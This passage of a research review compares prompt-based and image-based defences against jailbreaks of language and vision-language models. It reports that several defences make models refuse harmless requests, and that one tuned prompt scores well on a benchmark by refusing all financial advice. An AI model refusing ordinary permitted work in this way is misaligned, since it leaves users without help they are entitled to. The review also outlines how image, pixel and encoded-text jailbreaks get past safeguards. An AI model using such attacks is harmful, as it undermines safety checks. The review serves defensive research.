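4. The model answers again from the question and the description, without the picture. The prompt tells it to be "HARMLESS and ETHICAL".

In one example, the picture contains a phrase about hacking into a bank account. The model first gives instructions, then recognises them as harmful. Its description of the picture repeats the phrase as ordinary text, and this time the model refuses.

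The self-check comes after the first answer because harm is easier to recognise in the answer than in the request. Five open models judged 1,000 answers with accuracies between 87% and 97%. The test was fairly easy because the safe answers came from ordinary conversations and the unsafe ones from harmful requests, so a model could do well by recognising the type of question.

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on the eight harmful categories of MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4 as the judge and people checking its verdicts. These are the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a rate of 18.1% on text alone:

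| Picture | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Writing | 51.9% | 9.7% |
| Both | 51.2% | 13.6% |

The undefended rates for writing are averages of the paper's category results. The paper prints averages equivalent to about 68%, but these don't match its category results or the improvements it reports. With ECSO, the other four models had rates between 15% and 22% on pictures that combined both types.

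ECSO made LLaVA safer than it was on text alone, so restoring the model's text safety can't be the whole explanation. Gou and colleagues attribute the extra safety to the wording in the last step. They also tested putting the picture back alongside the description on VLSafe, a set of openly harmful questions with harmless pictures. The attack success rate was about 80% without a defence, 8.2% with ECSO, and 14.4% with the picture put back, so removing the picture accounts for only about six points of the 71-point drop. Removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture.

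The clearest support for the original explanation is a simpler test on VLSafe. All five models gave almost no harmful answers without pictures, but four of them answered harmfully about 80% of the time when the pictures were included. The questions made sense without the pictures, so missing information doesn't explain why the models gave so few harmful answers without them.

ECSO can't protect against requests that the language model would answer even without a picture. In the politics and professional categories, fewer than 15% of text-only answers met the benchmark's standard, so Gou and colleagues left these categories out of their main results. Jia and colleagues found that ECSO reduced FigStep's success rate on GPT-4o only from 9.7% to 8.3%. It did more against an attack that transforms the request to disguise it, reducing the success rate from 56.6% to 27.5%.

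### When an irrelevant picture helps the defence

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite effect in *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*. They disguised harmful requests as code or formal logic and sent each one either alone or with an unrelated "decoy" picture, usually an image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape. Each test used 100 requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates with ECSO in place.

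| Model | Code: no picture | Code: decoy | Logic: no picture | Logic: decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 21% | 55% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 10% | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 4% | 62% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 56% | 41% |

A blank picture and a photograph worked about as well, so the content of the decoy hardly mattered. The effect also appeared on three open models with no outside filter, although it was weak on one.

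The likely reason is that, in this version of ECSO, the self-check runs only if the request includes a picture. A text-only request gets the model's first answer unchecked, which is why ECSO alone had no effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on code. The decoy triggers the check. An operator could presumably get much of the benefit by checking every answer without a decoy, but the study tested only no defence, ECSO and a written safety instruction.

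The study's worked example of ECSO also has a problem. The self-check and the final prompt both contain the original harmful question in plain words, but a real operator would have only the disguised version. If the other tests worked the same way, the results probably overstate the defence's value.

The study therefore gives little support to the idea that image vectors escape safety training. The pictures never contained the harmful content, and the main change was whether the check ran. The study does suggest that newer models respond to pictures differently. Without a defence, a decoy changed the attack success rate by between −9 and +1 points, so it made the models no more compliant. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 3% to 62% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 22% to 79% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers have since improved safety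 training for images, but they did not test this.

Adding a decoy only when a detector flags a request as disguised avoids most of these refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 11% of harmless requests with the detector and 77% with a decoy on every request. The detector caught nearly all the requests disguised as code but only 12% to 16% of those disguised as logic.

### What a caption loses

A caption can leave out colour, texture and the arrangement of objects. Gou and colleagues reduce this loss by including the user's question when they ask for the caption. In one example, the question depended on where two elephants were standing. A general caption omitted their positions and led to a wrong answer, while the caption written using the question included them.

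Few ordinary questions reach the captioning step. On three general benchmarks, the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers, and ECSO barely changed the scores. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions about pictures, and 30.6 with ECSO. Zou and colleagues, who were testing a rival defence, report that ECSO lowered the same model's score from 30.5 to 25.4. Gou and colleagues found only one flagged answer on MM-Vet, which could lower the score by less than half a point, so either the self-check flagged many more answers in the later test or the two groups ran ECSO differently.

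The loss matters most for harmless questions that look dangerous, which such benchmarks rarely include. Suppose a parent photographs a pill found on the floor and asks what it would do to a toddler. If the self-check flags the answer, the model has to answer again from a description such as "a small white pill", which omits the markings that identify it.

Captions also protect better against some of the three kinds of attack than others. They work best when the attack is written in the image, because the model can copy the words into its description. When the picture supplies the meaning, the caption helps only if it mentions the detail that makes the request harmful. When the pixels have been altered, the model still sees the altered picture as it checks the answer and writes the caption, so the attack could affect both steps. Gou and colleagues show ECSO stopping one such attack, but a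 single example is weak evidence. A defensive prompt designed for multimodal models avoids losing detail, because the model still has the picture when it answers.

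## Do optimised defensive prompts work on images and text together?

Optimised defensive prompts can stop many image jailbreaks, but they sometimes work little better than handwritten instructions. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time with a learned suffix and 25.7% with a handwritten sentence. The evidence is even weaker for optimising a prompt on text and then using it unchanged with images. One such suffix made a model's answers safer in one test and more harmful in another.

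### Reusing a prompt optimised on text

Zhou and colleagues state that RPO does not cover multimodal models, and nobody seems to have published a test of PAT, RPO or BPO on image jailbreaks. Testing PAT would be fairly easy because LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 both use Vicuna as their language model, and Mo and colleagues have already optimised a prefix for Vicuna.

The one test of DRO is in *BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which compares its own defence with a safety prompt described as optimised with DRO. On three open models, this prompt reduced the average success rate of two text attacks from 60% to 21%. It helped less against two attacks that alter a picture's pixels, reducing the rate from 56% to 33%. However, the paper also reports results for the DRO prompt on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model that does not let users supply vectors. The prompt may therefore have been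 ordinary text there, and possibly on the open models too.

The results for Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) conflict. In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) added DPP's suffix for Llama 2 to harmful image-and-text requests in ten languages. On Qwen3-VL, a family of recent open models, the suffix raised the attack success rate by a relative 73.5% in English and Chinese, which implies a rise from about 25% to roughly 43%. In the other languages it raised the rate by a relative 52.4%, which implies a rise from about 33% to roughly 50%.

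Shi, Shao and colleagues suggest that the suffix pushes the model into deep reasoning and so makes it follow instructions too readily. But the only request in the suffix is for "a thorough response", and Qwen3-VL may simply have given one. If the suffix protects Llama 2 by disrupting jailbreaks, it had little to disrupt here, because the requests in this benchmark are mostly straightforward.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MTMCS-Bench*, found the opposite on Qwen3-VL-8B, apparently with the same suffix. Each test is a three-message conversation about a picture. In harmful conversations, the user either reveals the harmful aim gradually or states it at once and then asks innocent-looking questions. GPT-5-mini scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 5. DPP raised the average score from 2.42 to 3.74 when the aim emerged gradually and from 2.87 to 4.05 when the user stated it at once.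 Helpfulness in harmless conversations stayed the same or rose slightly.

But the model did not become better at recognising harm. When the user stated a harmful aim at the start, the model picked the right description of it from four options 76% of the time without DPP and 54% with it. The two studies are hard to reconcile because they tested the same family of models. Operators can't assume from either study that a suffix optimised on text will be safe to use with images.

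### AdaShield: instructions to inspect the picture

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends models against images that contain harmful writing or scenes. Its fixed version places a manually written prompt before the user's text. The prompt tells the model to check the image for signs of harmful activity, consider the image and text together, reply "I am sorry" if the content is dangerous, and otherwise carry out the request.

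The adaptive version builds a collection of more specific prompts:

1. The model receives a harmful request with the current defensive prompt.
2. If its answer contains no refusal phrase, a second model, Vicuna 13B, reads the failed prompt and the answer and writes a better prompt.
3. These steps repeat until the model refuses.
4. AdaShield tests the new prompt on a few other requests, has GPT-4 rephrase it, and stores the successful versions with the request that led to them.

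As in GEPA, a language model learns from failures by analysing them in words. The check in the last step is lenient, because a prompt passes if fewer than 80% of the attacks in the validation set succeed.

AdaShield turns the text and picture of each new request into vectors with CLIP, a model that represents both kinds of input. It then finds the stored request with the highest cosine similarity. If the similarity is above 0.7, AdaShield adds the prompt paired with that stored request. Otherwise, it treats the new request as harmless and adds nothing. For example, a request with similarities of 0.81 and 0.64 to two stored requests would get the first one's prompt, while a holiday photograph whose best match is 0.55 would get none.

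The table shows the attack success rates, judged by refusal phrases, along with scores on MM-Vet, the general test of questions about pictures.

| Model | Defence | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 75.8% | 70.5% | 36.8 |
| | Fixed | 24.4% | 26.1% | 35.2 |
| | Adaptive | 15.2% | 10.5% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM | None | 83.6% | 85.2% | 50.0 |
| | Fixed | 16.1% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
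| | Adaptive | 1.4% | 0.0% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 65.8% | 95.7% | 14.8 |
| | Fixed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| | Adaptive | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.9 |

The handwritten prompt accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but it left MiniGPT-v2 almost unable to answer ordinary questions. The adaptive version of AdaShield restored that ability, probably because its filter adds a defensive prompt only when a query resembles a stored attack, and most MM-Vet questions don't.

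Refining the prompts reduced attack success more than matching them to requests did. For LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 24.4% with the fixed prompt, 18.2% with a randomly chosen stored prompt and 15.2% with the best match. For CogVLM, the rates were 16.1%, 4.6% and 1.4%. The stored prompts were much less useful on another model. When LLaVA used the prompts written for CogVLM, 22.3% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded, only slightly less than with the fixed prompt.

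One of the refined prompts tells the model that it is not an economist, must start its answer with "I am sorry", and must refuse to offer any financial suggestion. It also cites the benchmark's category number. Since MM-SafetyBench requires disclaimers on such questions, refusing to give any advice is a sure way to score well. A person who photographs a pension statement and asks what it means might get the same refusal, and MM-Vet contains few questions that would reveal this.

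Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that a defensive prompt must tell the model exactly how to refuse. When they replaced "I am sorry" with a general instruction not to engage, the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench rose from 16.1% to 74.7% on CogVLM. But the judge looked for phrases such as "I am sorry", so the change affected the scoring as well as the model. The main results are more reliable, because a check by GPT also found large reductions. In that check, FigStep's success rate on LLaVA fell from 87.2% without a defence to 35.6% with the fixed prompt and 22.3% with the adaptive version.

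*MMJ-Bench* (2024) found a smaller gap between the two versions. Without a defence, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded about 22% of the time on average across six open models. The fixed prompt reduced this to 3.5% and the adaptive version to 2.0%, though the fixed prompt did slightly better on one model.

### UniGuard: protective noise and a suffix

*UniGuard* (Oh, Jin et al., 2024) optimises additions to both the image and the text. It uses gradients, as pixel attacks do, but to make harmful answers less likely.

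Let a be a picture altered by an attacker, s the system prompt, and c₁ to c_n a set of harmful sentences. UniGuard looks for the noise v that minimises

log p(c₁ | s, a + v) + … + log p(c_n | s, a + v),

with no number in v larger than a limit ε. The largest limit tested was 64/255, or a quarter of the range from black to white. The operator then adds the same noise to every picture. UniGuard finds a suffix of 16 tokens for the same purpose, using AutoPrompt's method of swapping tokens while the protective noise is in place.

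Like RPO's objective, this one contains no harmless requests. It also does not specify what the model should write instead of the harmful sentences. The search used a single altered picture, and Oh, Jin and colleagues kept the others for testing.

They tested LLaVA-1.5 with altered pictures and text prompts that tend to draw out offensive replies. These are the success rates when the attacker could change the pixels without limit:

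| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| Handwritten sentence | 67.4% |
| Optimised suffix | 56.2% |
| Slight blur | 39.0% |
| Protective noise | 38.8% |
| Retraining on safety examples (VLGuard) | 33.4% |
| Noise and handwritten sentence | 25.7% |
| Noise and optimised suffix | 25.2% |

The handwritten sentence tells the model not to include harmful content. Without the noise, the optimised suffix beat this sentence by 11 percentage points, but with it, the gap was half a point. When the attacker could make only limited changes to the pixels, the gap was 1.6 points. Treating the image and text together clearly helped, but optimising the wording added little.

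The value of optimising the noise is also doubtful, because a simple blur worked just as well. The main comparison by Oh, Jin and colleagues does not include a blur combined with the handwritten sentence. That test would show whether the operator needs to optimise anything.

The test judged whether a jailbreak succeeded using Perspective, a service that rates text for toxicity, threats, profanity and similar qualities. This measure is narrower than usual, because polite, accurate instructions for a crime could pass as safe. UniGuard may therefore be better at preventing abusive language than at preventing dangerous help.

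Oh, Jin and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures. They recommend the handwritten sentence for more fluent answers and less computation, and the optimised suffix for stricter security. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the handwritten sentence, without the optimised suffix, as its UniGuard baseline.

### BlueSuffix: rewriting the request and adding a suffix

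BlueSuffix handles each request in three stages. First, DiffPure, an existing program, adds random noise to the image and then removes it, which tends to erase an attacker's pixel changes. Next, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B rewrites the text. Finally, GPT-2, a small language model, writes a suffix for the rewritten text. The protected model receives only ordinary text and images, so the method works with black-box access.

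The rewriting stage differs from BPO. The rewriter is instructed to check whether the question might hide a risk. If so, it should rewrite the question so that the main model can more easily recognise the risk and refuse. If not, it should return the text unchanged. The rewriter therefore assesses safety before the main model receives the request.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning to maximise the average of

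R − β × D.

R is 1 if GPT-4o judges the main model's answer harmless and 0 if not. D measures how far GPT-2's word choices have moved from those of the original GPT-2, and β sets the penalty for this. Like UniGuard's objective, the reward does not measure helpfulness.

The table shows the average attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. BAP is an attack that changes the image's pixels and has a language model disguise the text.

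| Attack | What it changes | None | DiffPure | DRO prompt | DiffPure and DRO prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | Pixels | 49.2% | 40.0% | 38.3% | 24.2% | 0.0% |
| imgJP | Pixels | 62.0% | 39.3% | 28.3% | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG | Text | 54.7% | 53.7% | 19.7% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 66.3% | 66.3% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| BAP | Both | 60.6% | 26.9% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 6.9% |

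DiffPure, which cleans only images, did almost nothing against text attacks. Against pixel attacks, cleaning the image and adding a safety prompt worked better together than either did alone, as in UniGuard. BlueSuffix used GPT-4o both to reward GPT-2 during training and to judge the final results, so some of its advantage may come from being tuned to GPT-4o's judgments.

The BAP result may also be too favourable. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues trained GPT-2 on BAP attacks made from MM-SafetyBench, and their results for each category match the full number of questions in the benchmark, so the test seems to include questions used in training. In a fairer test on RedTeam-2K, a separate set of 2,000 harmful requests, BlueSuffix reduced BAP's success rate from 80.2% to 7.1% on LLaVA, from 82.2% to 14.9% on MiniGPT-4, and from about 51% to 2.4% on Gemini. This is good evidence that it works on new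 requests and on a model not used in training.

Most of the protection against BAP seems to come from the text. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues found that rewriting alone was quite effective and the suffix alone did about as well. Combining the two worked better than rewriting the text and cleaning the picture. However, rewriting without a suffix sometimes turned a request into a stronger jailbreak, a risk BPO would also face. The rewriter does not need to be a leading model, since the results on LLaVA were nearly the same with Llama 3 8B (5.0%) as with GPT-4o (4.7%).

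GPT-2 receives only the text of a new request, so the picture has no effect on the suffix it writes. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues describe the suffix as using information from both the picture and the text, but pictures influenced only GPT-2's training, through the main model's answers.

To support their view, they measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The picture and text had 4.37 units of mutual information with the answer, and adding the suffix raised this to 4.47. This proves very little, because

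I(picture, text, suffix; answer) = I(picture, text; answer) + I(suffix; answer | picture, text),

and the last term can never be negative. Adding anything at all, even an unrelated sentence, would leave the true value the same or raise it.

On 500 harmless requests, the benign pass rate was 81.6% without a defence, 78.0% with BlueSuffix and 74.8% with the DRO prompt. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues took the requests from AlpacaEval, a set of text questions, and paired each one with a harmless picture. A model could answer most of them without looking at the picture, so the test would not show whether cleaning the pictures had removed small print or other details that a user might ask about.

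### DefenSee: describing the picture in the prompt

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) combines written descriptions of the image with a safety instruction. One program marks the areas of the image that most influence an image-recognition network, another cuts out the main objects, and a third extracts any text. GPT-4o describes the marked areas and the cut-out objects. The software then puts the descriptions, the extracted text and the user's request into a template with instructions for the model to act as a "security auditor", assess the request, and either refuse or answer it safely.

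Wang, Fok and Thing describe DefenSee's template as chain-of-thought prompting, although it does not ask the model to write out its reasoning. They wrote the template by hand and tuned only the thresholds for using it. The prompt therefore depends on the input, but no program optimised its wording.

The table gives the average attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench and the share of MM-Vet questions that the models wrongly refused.

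| Defence | Attacks, MiniGPT-4 | Attacks, LLaVA | False refusals, MiniGPT-4 | False refusals, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| ECSO | 43.0% | 35.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| AdaShield, fixed | 10.3% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 30.3% |
| AdaShield, adaptive | 8.1% | 0.2% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| DefenSee | 1.4% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 13.8% |

DefenSee stopped the most attacks but refused one in eight ordinary questions, which would annoy many users. AdaShield's filter also prevented far fewer false refusals on LLaVA than its paper suggests. ECSO, which replaces the picture with a caption when the model judges its own answer harmful, stopped few attacks on this benchmark, partly because the benchmark includes political and professional categories that ECSO was unlikely to help with. But it did little against illegal-activity attacks either. On MiniGPT-4, those with writing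 in the picture succeeded 30.9% of the time without a defence and 26.8% with ECSO.

None of the three image programs was essential. In one test, 1.8% of attacks succeeded with all three and at most 2.3% with any one removed, a difference of about eight answers in 1,680. Wang, Fok and Thing did not test the template with a single ordinary caption, which might have worked nearly as well. They used GPT-4o to write the descriptions, whereas ECSO used the small models it was protecting. DefenSee's advantage over ECSO could therefore come from better descriptions, the template, or both.

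Other defences also tailor the defensive prompt to the request. *RapGuard* (2024) generates a safety rationale from the image and text and bases the prompt on it. *SHIELD* uses a classifier to choose guidance for the type of harm and to decide whether to block, reframe or forward the request. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) report that it reduced successful jailbreaks on five models without a loss of usefulness.

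In *Enhanced MLLM Black-Box Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Zhong, Fok and Thing (2025) moved the defensive instruction to the start of AdaShield's prompt, because models can give more attention to earlier tokens. They report better protection. But the best position may depend on the defence. On text alone, Xiong and colleagues found that DPP worked better as a suffix than as a prefix.

### Which image attacks have these defences faced?

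Most of these methods have been tested only against the kinds of attack they were designed to stop. The table shows what each paper's main experiments covered.

| Defence | Altered pixels | Harmful writing or scenes in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| AdaShield | No | Yes |
| UniGuard | Yes | No |
| BlueSuffix | Yes | No |
| DefenSee | No | Yes |

The gaps matter because the methods depend on different signs of an attack. If harmless-looking text refers to harmful writing in a picture, BlueSuffix's rewriter and suffix writer receive only the harmless text. DiffPure removes small disturbances from the picture and would presumably leave large letters readable. AdaShield has the opposite weakness because it relies on the model to inspect the picture, and altered pixels can make the model misinterpret it. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed AdaShield only for harmful writing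 and scenes.

An operator could clean the picture and also tell the model to inspect it. Results for DiffPure combined with the DRO prompt suggest that this would help against altered pixels, but they do not cover harmful writing.

There is better evidence that optimised prompts generalise to new requests, including BlueSuffix's results on RedTeam-2K. Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested AdaShield on types of harm absent from its search. On LLaVA, prompts developed on political, professional and privacy questions allowed 11.0% of attacks in other categories, such as fraud and hate speech. Prompts developed on those other categories allowed 27.4% of attacks on the political, professional and privacy questions, compared with 18.9% for prompts developed on those questions themselves.

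Few tests involve recent models. Liu, Kim and colleagues tested adaptive AdaShield in conversations with Qwen3-VL-8B. It raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.49 when the harmful aim emerged gradually and from 2.87 to 3.89 when the user stated it at the start. DPP, which Xiong and colleagues had optimised without any images, scored slightly higher both times. AdaShield's search used single requests with harmful writing or scenes, so it may have had little advantage in conversations about everyday photographs.

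On Gemini 3, Shi, Shao and colleagues tested only a handwritten self-check, in which the model judges its own answer and withholds it if it seems harmful. The attack success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% in English and Chinese and from 25.3% to 19.7% in eight other languages. This result is little evidence about how well optimised prompts work, but it shows that a leading model still had failures for a defence to prevent. All of these experiments used still pictures, and there seem to be no published tests of optimised defensive prompts against jailbreaks in audio or video.

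## Do the results hold on other models, and what do ordinary users lose?

Optimised defensive prompts have mostly done worse in other researchers' tests than in the papers that introduced them. In the broadest comparison, PAT and RPO left two of five models about as vulnerable as before. RPO protected a third model, Vicuna, but made it fail to help with 88% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

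### PAT, RPO and DRO on five models

Obidov and colleagues tested the three defences and their own, DDPO, against nine kinds of attack, with 230 prompts for each kind: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, PAIR, and six gradient searches. The table gives average attack success rates, with a separate column for plain requests to the undefended model.

| Model | Plain requests, no defence | All attacks, no defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
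|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65% | 9.63% | 8.74% | 3.53% | 6.09% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.29% | 6.77% | 5.70% | 2.56% | 1.64% |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.91% | 35.39% | 21.26% | 2.95% | 16.23% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 26.21% | 59.52% | 62.13% | 57.97% | 40.05% |
| OpenChat 7B | 62.94% | 71.20% | 69.28% | 71.40% | 62.85% |

Of the three, only DRO reduced the rate on every model, and even then most attacks on OpenChat succeeded. DDPO kept the rate at or below 1.40% throughout.

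The slight increases for PAT on DeepSeek and RPO on OpenChat are probably not real, since chance alone can produce a gap of nearly three points with 2,070 prompts per model. The undefended models also seem to have answered a different number of prompts from the defended ones. The paper reports a rate of 40.12% for GCG on undefended Vicuna, which doesn't fit 230 prompts, because 92 successes would give 40.00% and 93 would give 40.43%. The rates with a defence do fit 230 prompts, so comparisons between defences are safer than comparisons with no defence.

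Obidov and colleagues had a reason to want the older methods to do badly, and their implementation notes cover only DDPO. A method that hasn't been carefully tuned will usually look worse than it is. Mo and colleagues also tested PAT on Llama 2 7B, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. Mo and colleagues reported that PAT reduced PAIR's success rate from 60% to 1%, whereas Obidov and colleagues found that it rose from 3.8% to 5.2%. The two groups evidently ran very different versions of PAIR or judged the answers very differently. Zhou and colleagues measured 4% for PAIR on the undefended model, which suggests that Mo and colleagues' starting rate was the unusual one.

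### Harmless requests that look suspicious

Obidov and colleagues also gave each model 500 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. These are the benign pass rates:

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.4% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.5% | 75.8% | 70.6% | 92.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 90.9% | 79.0% | 11.8% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 91.5% | 86.8% | 97.6% | 95.4% |
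| OpenChat 7B | 96.5% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 98.0% |

DRO's average pass rate over the five models was 89.5%, slightly above the undefended 88.5%, so Obidov and colleagues are too broad in concluding that static defences severely harm usefulness by misclassifying harmless requests that look dangerous. The training data may explain why DRO does better than RPO and PAT. RPO's search uses no harmless requests, and few of the Bing questions in PAT's search would look dangerous. DRO's harmless questions share their verbs with harmful ones, so it has to learn to tell the two apart, which is what this test measures.

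Suppose Vicuna receives 1,000 jailbreak attempts and 10,000 harmless requests that look suspicious. Based on its test results, without a defence it would give about 354 harmful answers and fail to help with 909 harmless requests. With RPO, it would give about 30 harmful answers and fail to help with 8,820 harmless requests. RPO would therefore prevent about 324 harmful answers but cause 7,911 more failures to help.

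| Defence | Harmful answers prevented | Additional failures to help | Failures per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 141 | 1,191 | 8.4 |
| RPO | 324 | 7,911 | 24.4 |
| DRO | 192 | 551 | 2.9 |

The last column depends on the mix of requests. If jailbreaks and suspicious-looking harmless requests were equally common, RPO would cause 2.4 failures for each harmful answer prevented. The ratio also gets worse as the underlying model gets safer, because there are fewer harmful answers to prevent. With the original mix of requests, RPO on Llama 3 would prevent 42 harmful answers and cause 2,385 additional failures, or about 57 failures for each harmful answer prevented.

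RPO also reduced Vicuna's MMLU score from 54.7% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Vicuna may have refused the questions, or the suffix may have impaired it so badly that it could no longer answer them. In the second case, part of RPO's protection on this model would come from making it unable to help anyone, including attackers.

### Conflicting results on general ability

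PAT reduced Llama 3's MMLU score from 65.5% to 42.8% in the same tests, and all three older defences lowered the score on every model. The papers that introduced PAT and RPO report hardly any loss. The choice of models can't explain the discrepancy, because some models appear in both sets of tests.

| Defence and model | Tested by | MMLU without defence | MMLU with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, Llama 2 7B | Mo and colleagues | 50.5% | 50.2% |
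| PAT, Llama 2 7B | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2% | 38.1% |
| DRO, Llama 2 7B | Mo and colleagues | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| DRO, Llama 2 7B | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2% | 33.9% |
| RPO, Llama 2 7B | Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 46% |
| RPO, Llama 2 7B | Obidov and colleagues | 50.2% | 39.3% |
| RPO, Vicuna 13B | Zhou and colleagues | 50% | 49% |
| RPO, Vicuna 13B | Obidov and colleagues | 54.7% | 26.0% |

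Favouritism doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Mo and colleagues found that DRO, a rival to their own PAT, lowered scores by less than a point. The answer format may explain it. Programs that score MMLU often look for a single letter, so a defence that made the model begin with a sentence would lower its score even when its answer was correct. Obidov and colleagues may also have used different strings or put them in a different place. The size of the loss remains uncertain until someone repeats the tests with the same strings and scoring.

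On MT-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found that RPO lowered Vicuna 13B's score from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. PAT raised Vicuna 7B's score from 6.55 to 6.68, though a change this small could easily be chance. Mo and colleagues attribute the rise to better answers on coding and reasoning, which outweighed worse ones on science and the humanities.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that RPO does not cause unnecessary refusals, but they relied on MT-Bench and MMLU, which rarely test for them. *SoK* reports a high over-refusal rate for RPO on Llama 3.1, which suggests otherwise. Zhou and colleagues recommend adding the suffix only to longer messages, because strong attacks tend to be long and the suffix distracts the model most when the message is short. This would spare many ordinary users but leave no defence against short jailbreaks.

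### RPO against a handwritten reminder

In a more recent comparison, *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) tested RPO and a self-reminder on three diffusion language models. These models start with a row of blanks for the answer and fill them in over several steps, often several at a time, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers were promoting their own detector but had no obvious reason to favour either RPO or the reminder over the other, so their comparison avoids one of the problems with Obidov and colleagues' tests.

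The experiments used plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak, with the same judge model throughout. The test for over-refusal used 180 requests from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Measure | No defence | RPO | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Attacks | 63.3% | 43.5% | 28.4% |
| | Over-refusal | 12.2% | 28.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Attacks | 61.1% | 42.5% | 26.6% |
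| | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 28.3% | 20.6% |
| Dream 7B | Attacks | 44.3% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| | Over-refusal | 28.3% | 58.0% | 27.5% |

The handwritten reminder stopped more attacks and caused fewer refusals than RPO on all three models. The difference in over-refusal is too small to be certain on either LLaDA model alone, but is about 30 points on Dream. RPO was at some disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues developed it for models that write from left to right. A plain English sentence probably carries over to a new kind of model more easily than a string of code fragments.

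General benchmarks miss the problem because, in these tests, both defences made LLaDA refuse less than 1% of science, mathematics and programming questions. Neither defence helped against an attack designed for diffusion models, which succeeded on LLaDA at least 94% of the time.

Other text in the prompt can also change how well a defensive prompt works. Many operators include a few example conversations to show the model how to answer. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined such examples with two kinds of safety prompt on Pangu, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models. When the prompt gave the model the role of a safe assistant, adding examples raised the share of safe answers by 2.0 points on average. When the prompt instead gave the model the task of answering safely, adding examples lowered the share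 by 6.6 points on average and by as much as 21.2. The researchers think the examples draw attention away from the instruction. A defensive prompt that works well alone may therefore do worse in a product whose prompt also contains examples.

### Does a prompt only strengthen refusals the model has learned?

On Vicuna 13B, handwritten jailbreaks from a public website succeeded 79% of the time without the suffix and 70% with it. This is one of Zhou and colleagues' weakest results, and they explain it by their view that a suffix strengthens existing refusals.

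The results from Obidov and colleagues fit this idea fairly well for RPO. How often a model answers plain harmful requests shows how much it has learned to refuse. Without a defence, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna each answered fewer than 3% of these requests, and RPO reduced the overall attack success rate on those models by between 62% and 92% of its original value. DeepSeek answered 26% and OpenChat 63%, and RPO had almost no effect on either. Vicuna had evidently learned to refuse undisguised requests, even though it is usually called weakly trained for safety, so the suffix could strengthen an existing tendency to refuse.

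This could happen because PAT uses the model's own replies to plain harmful requests as its target refusals. If Obidov and colleagues followed the original procedure on OpenChat, more than half of those "refusals" may have been harmful answers, and PAT would have trained its prefix to produce them.

But PAT itself doesn't follow the pattern. It reduced the attack success rate by only 9% of its original value on Llama 2 and 16% on Llama 3, the two models that refused plain requests most reliably. Zhou and colleagues' HarmBench results are also mixed. RPO reduced the rate by 67% on Llama 2 and 38% on Vicuna, but by only 18% on GPT-4, which had far more safety training than Vicuna. This may be partly because they optimised the suffix on Llama 2.

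In Mo and colleagues' tests, the written instruction worked on Llama 2 but not on Vicuna. This seems to be a clearer contrast, although the Vicuna figures are probably a mistake.

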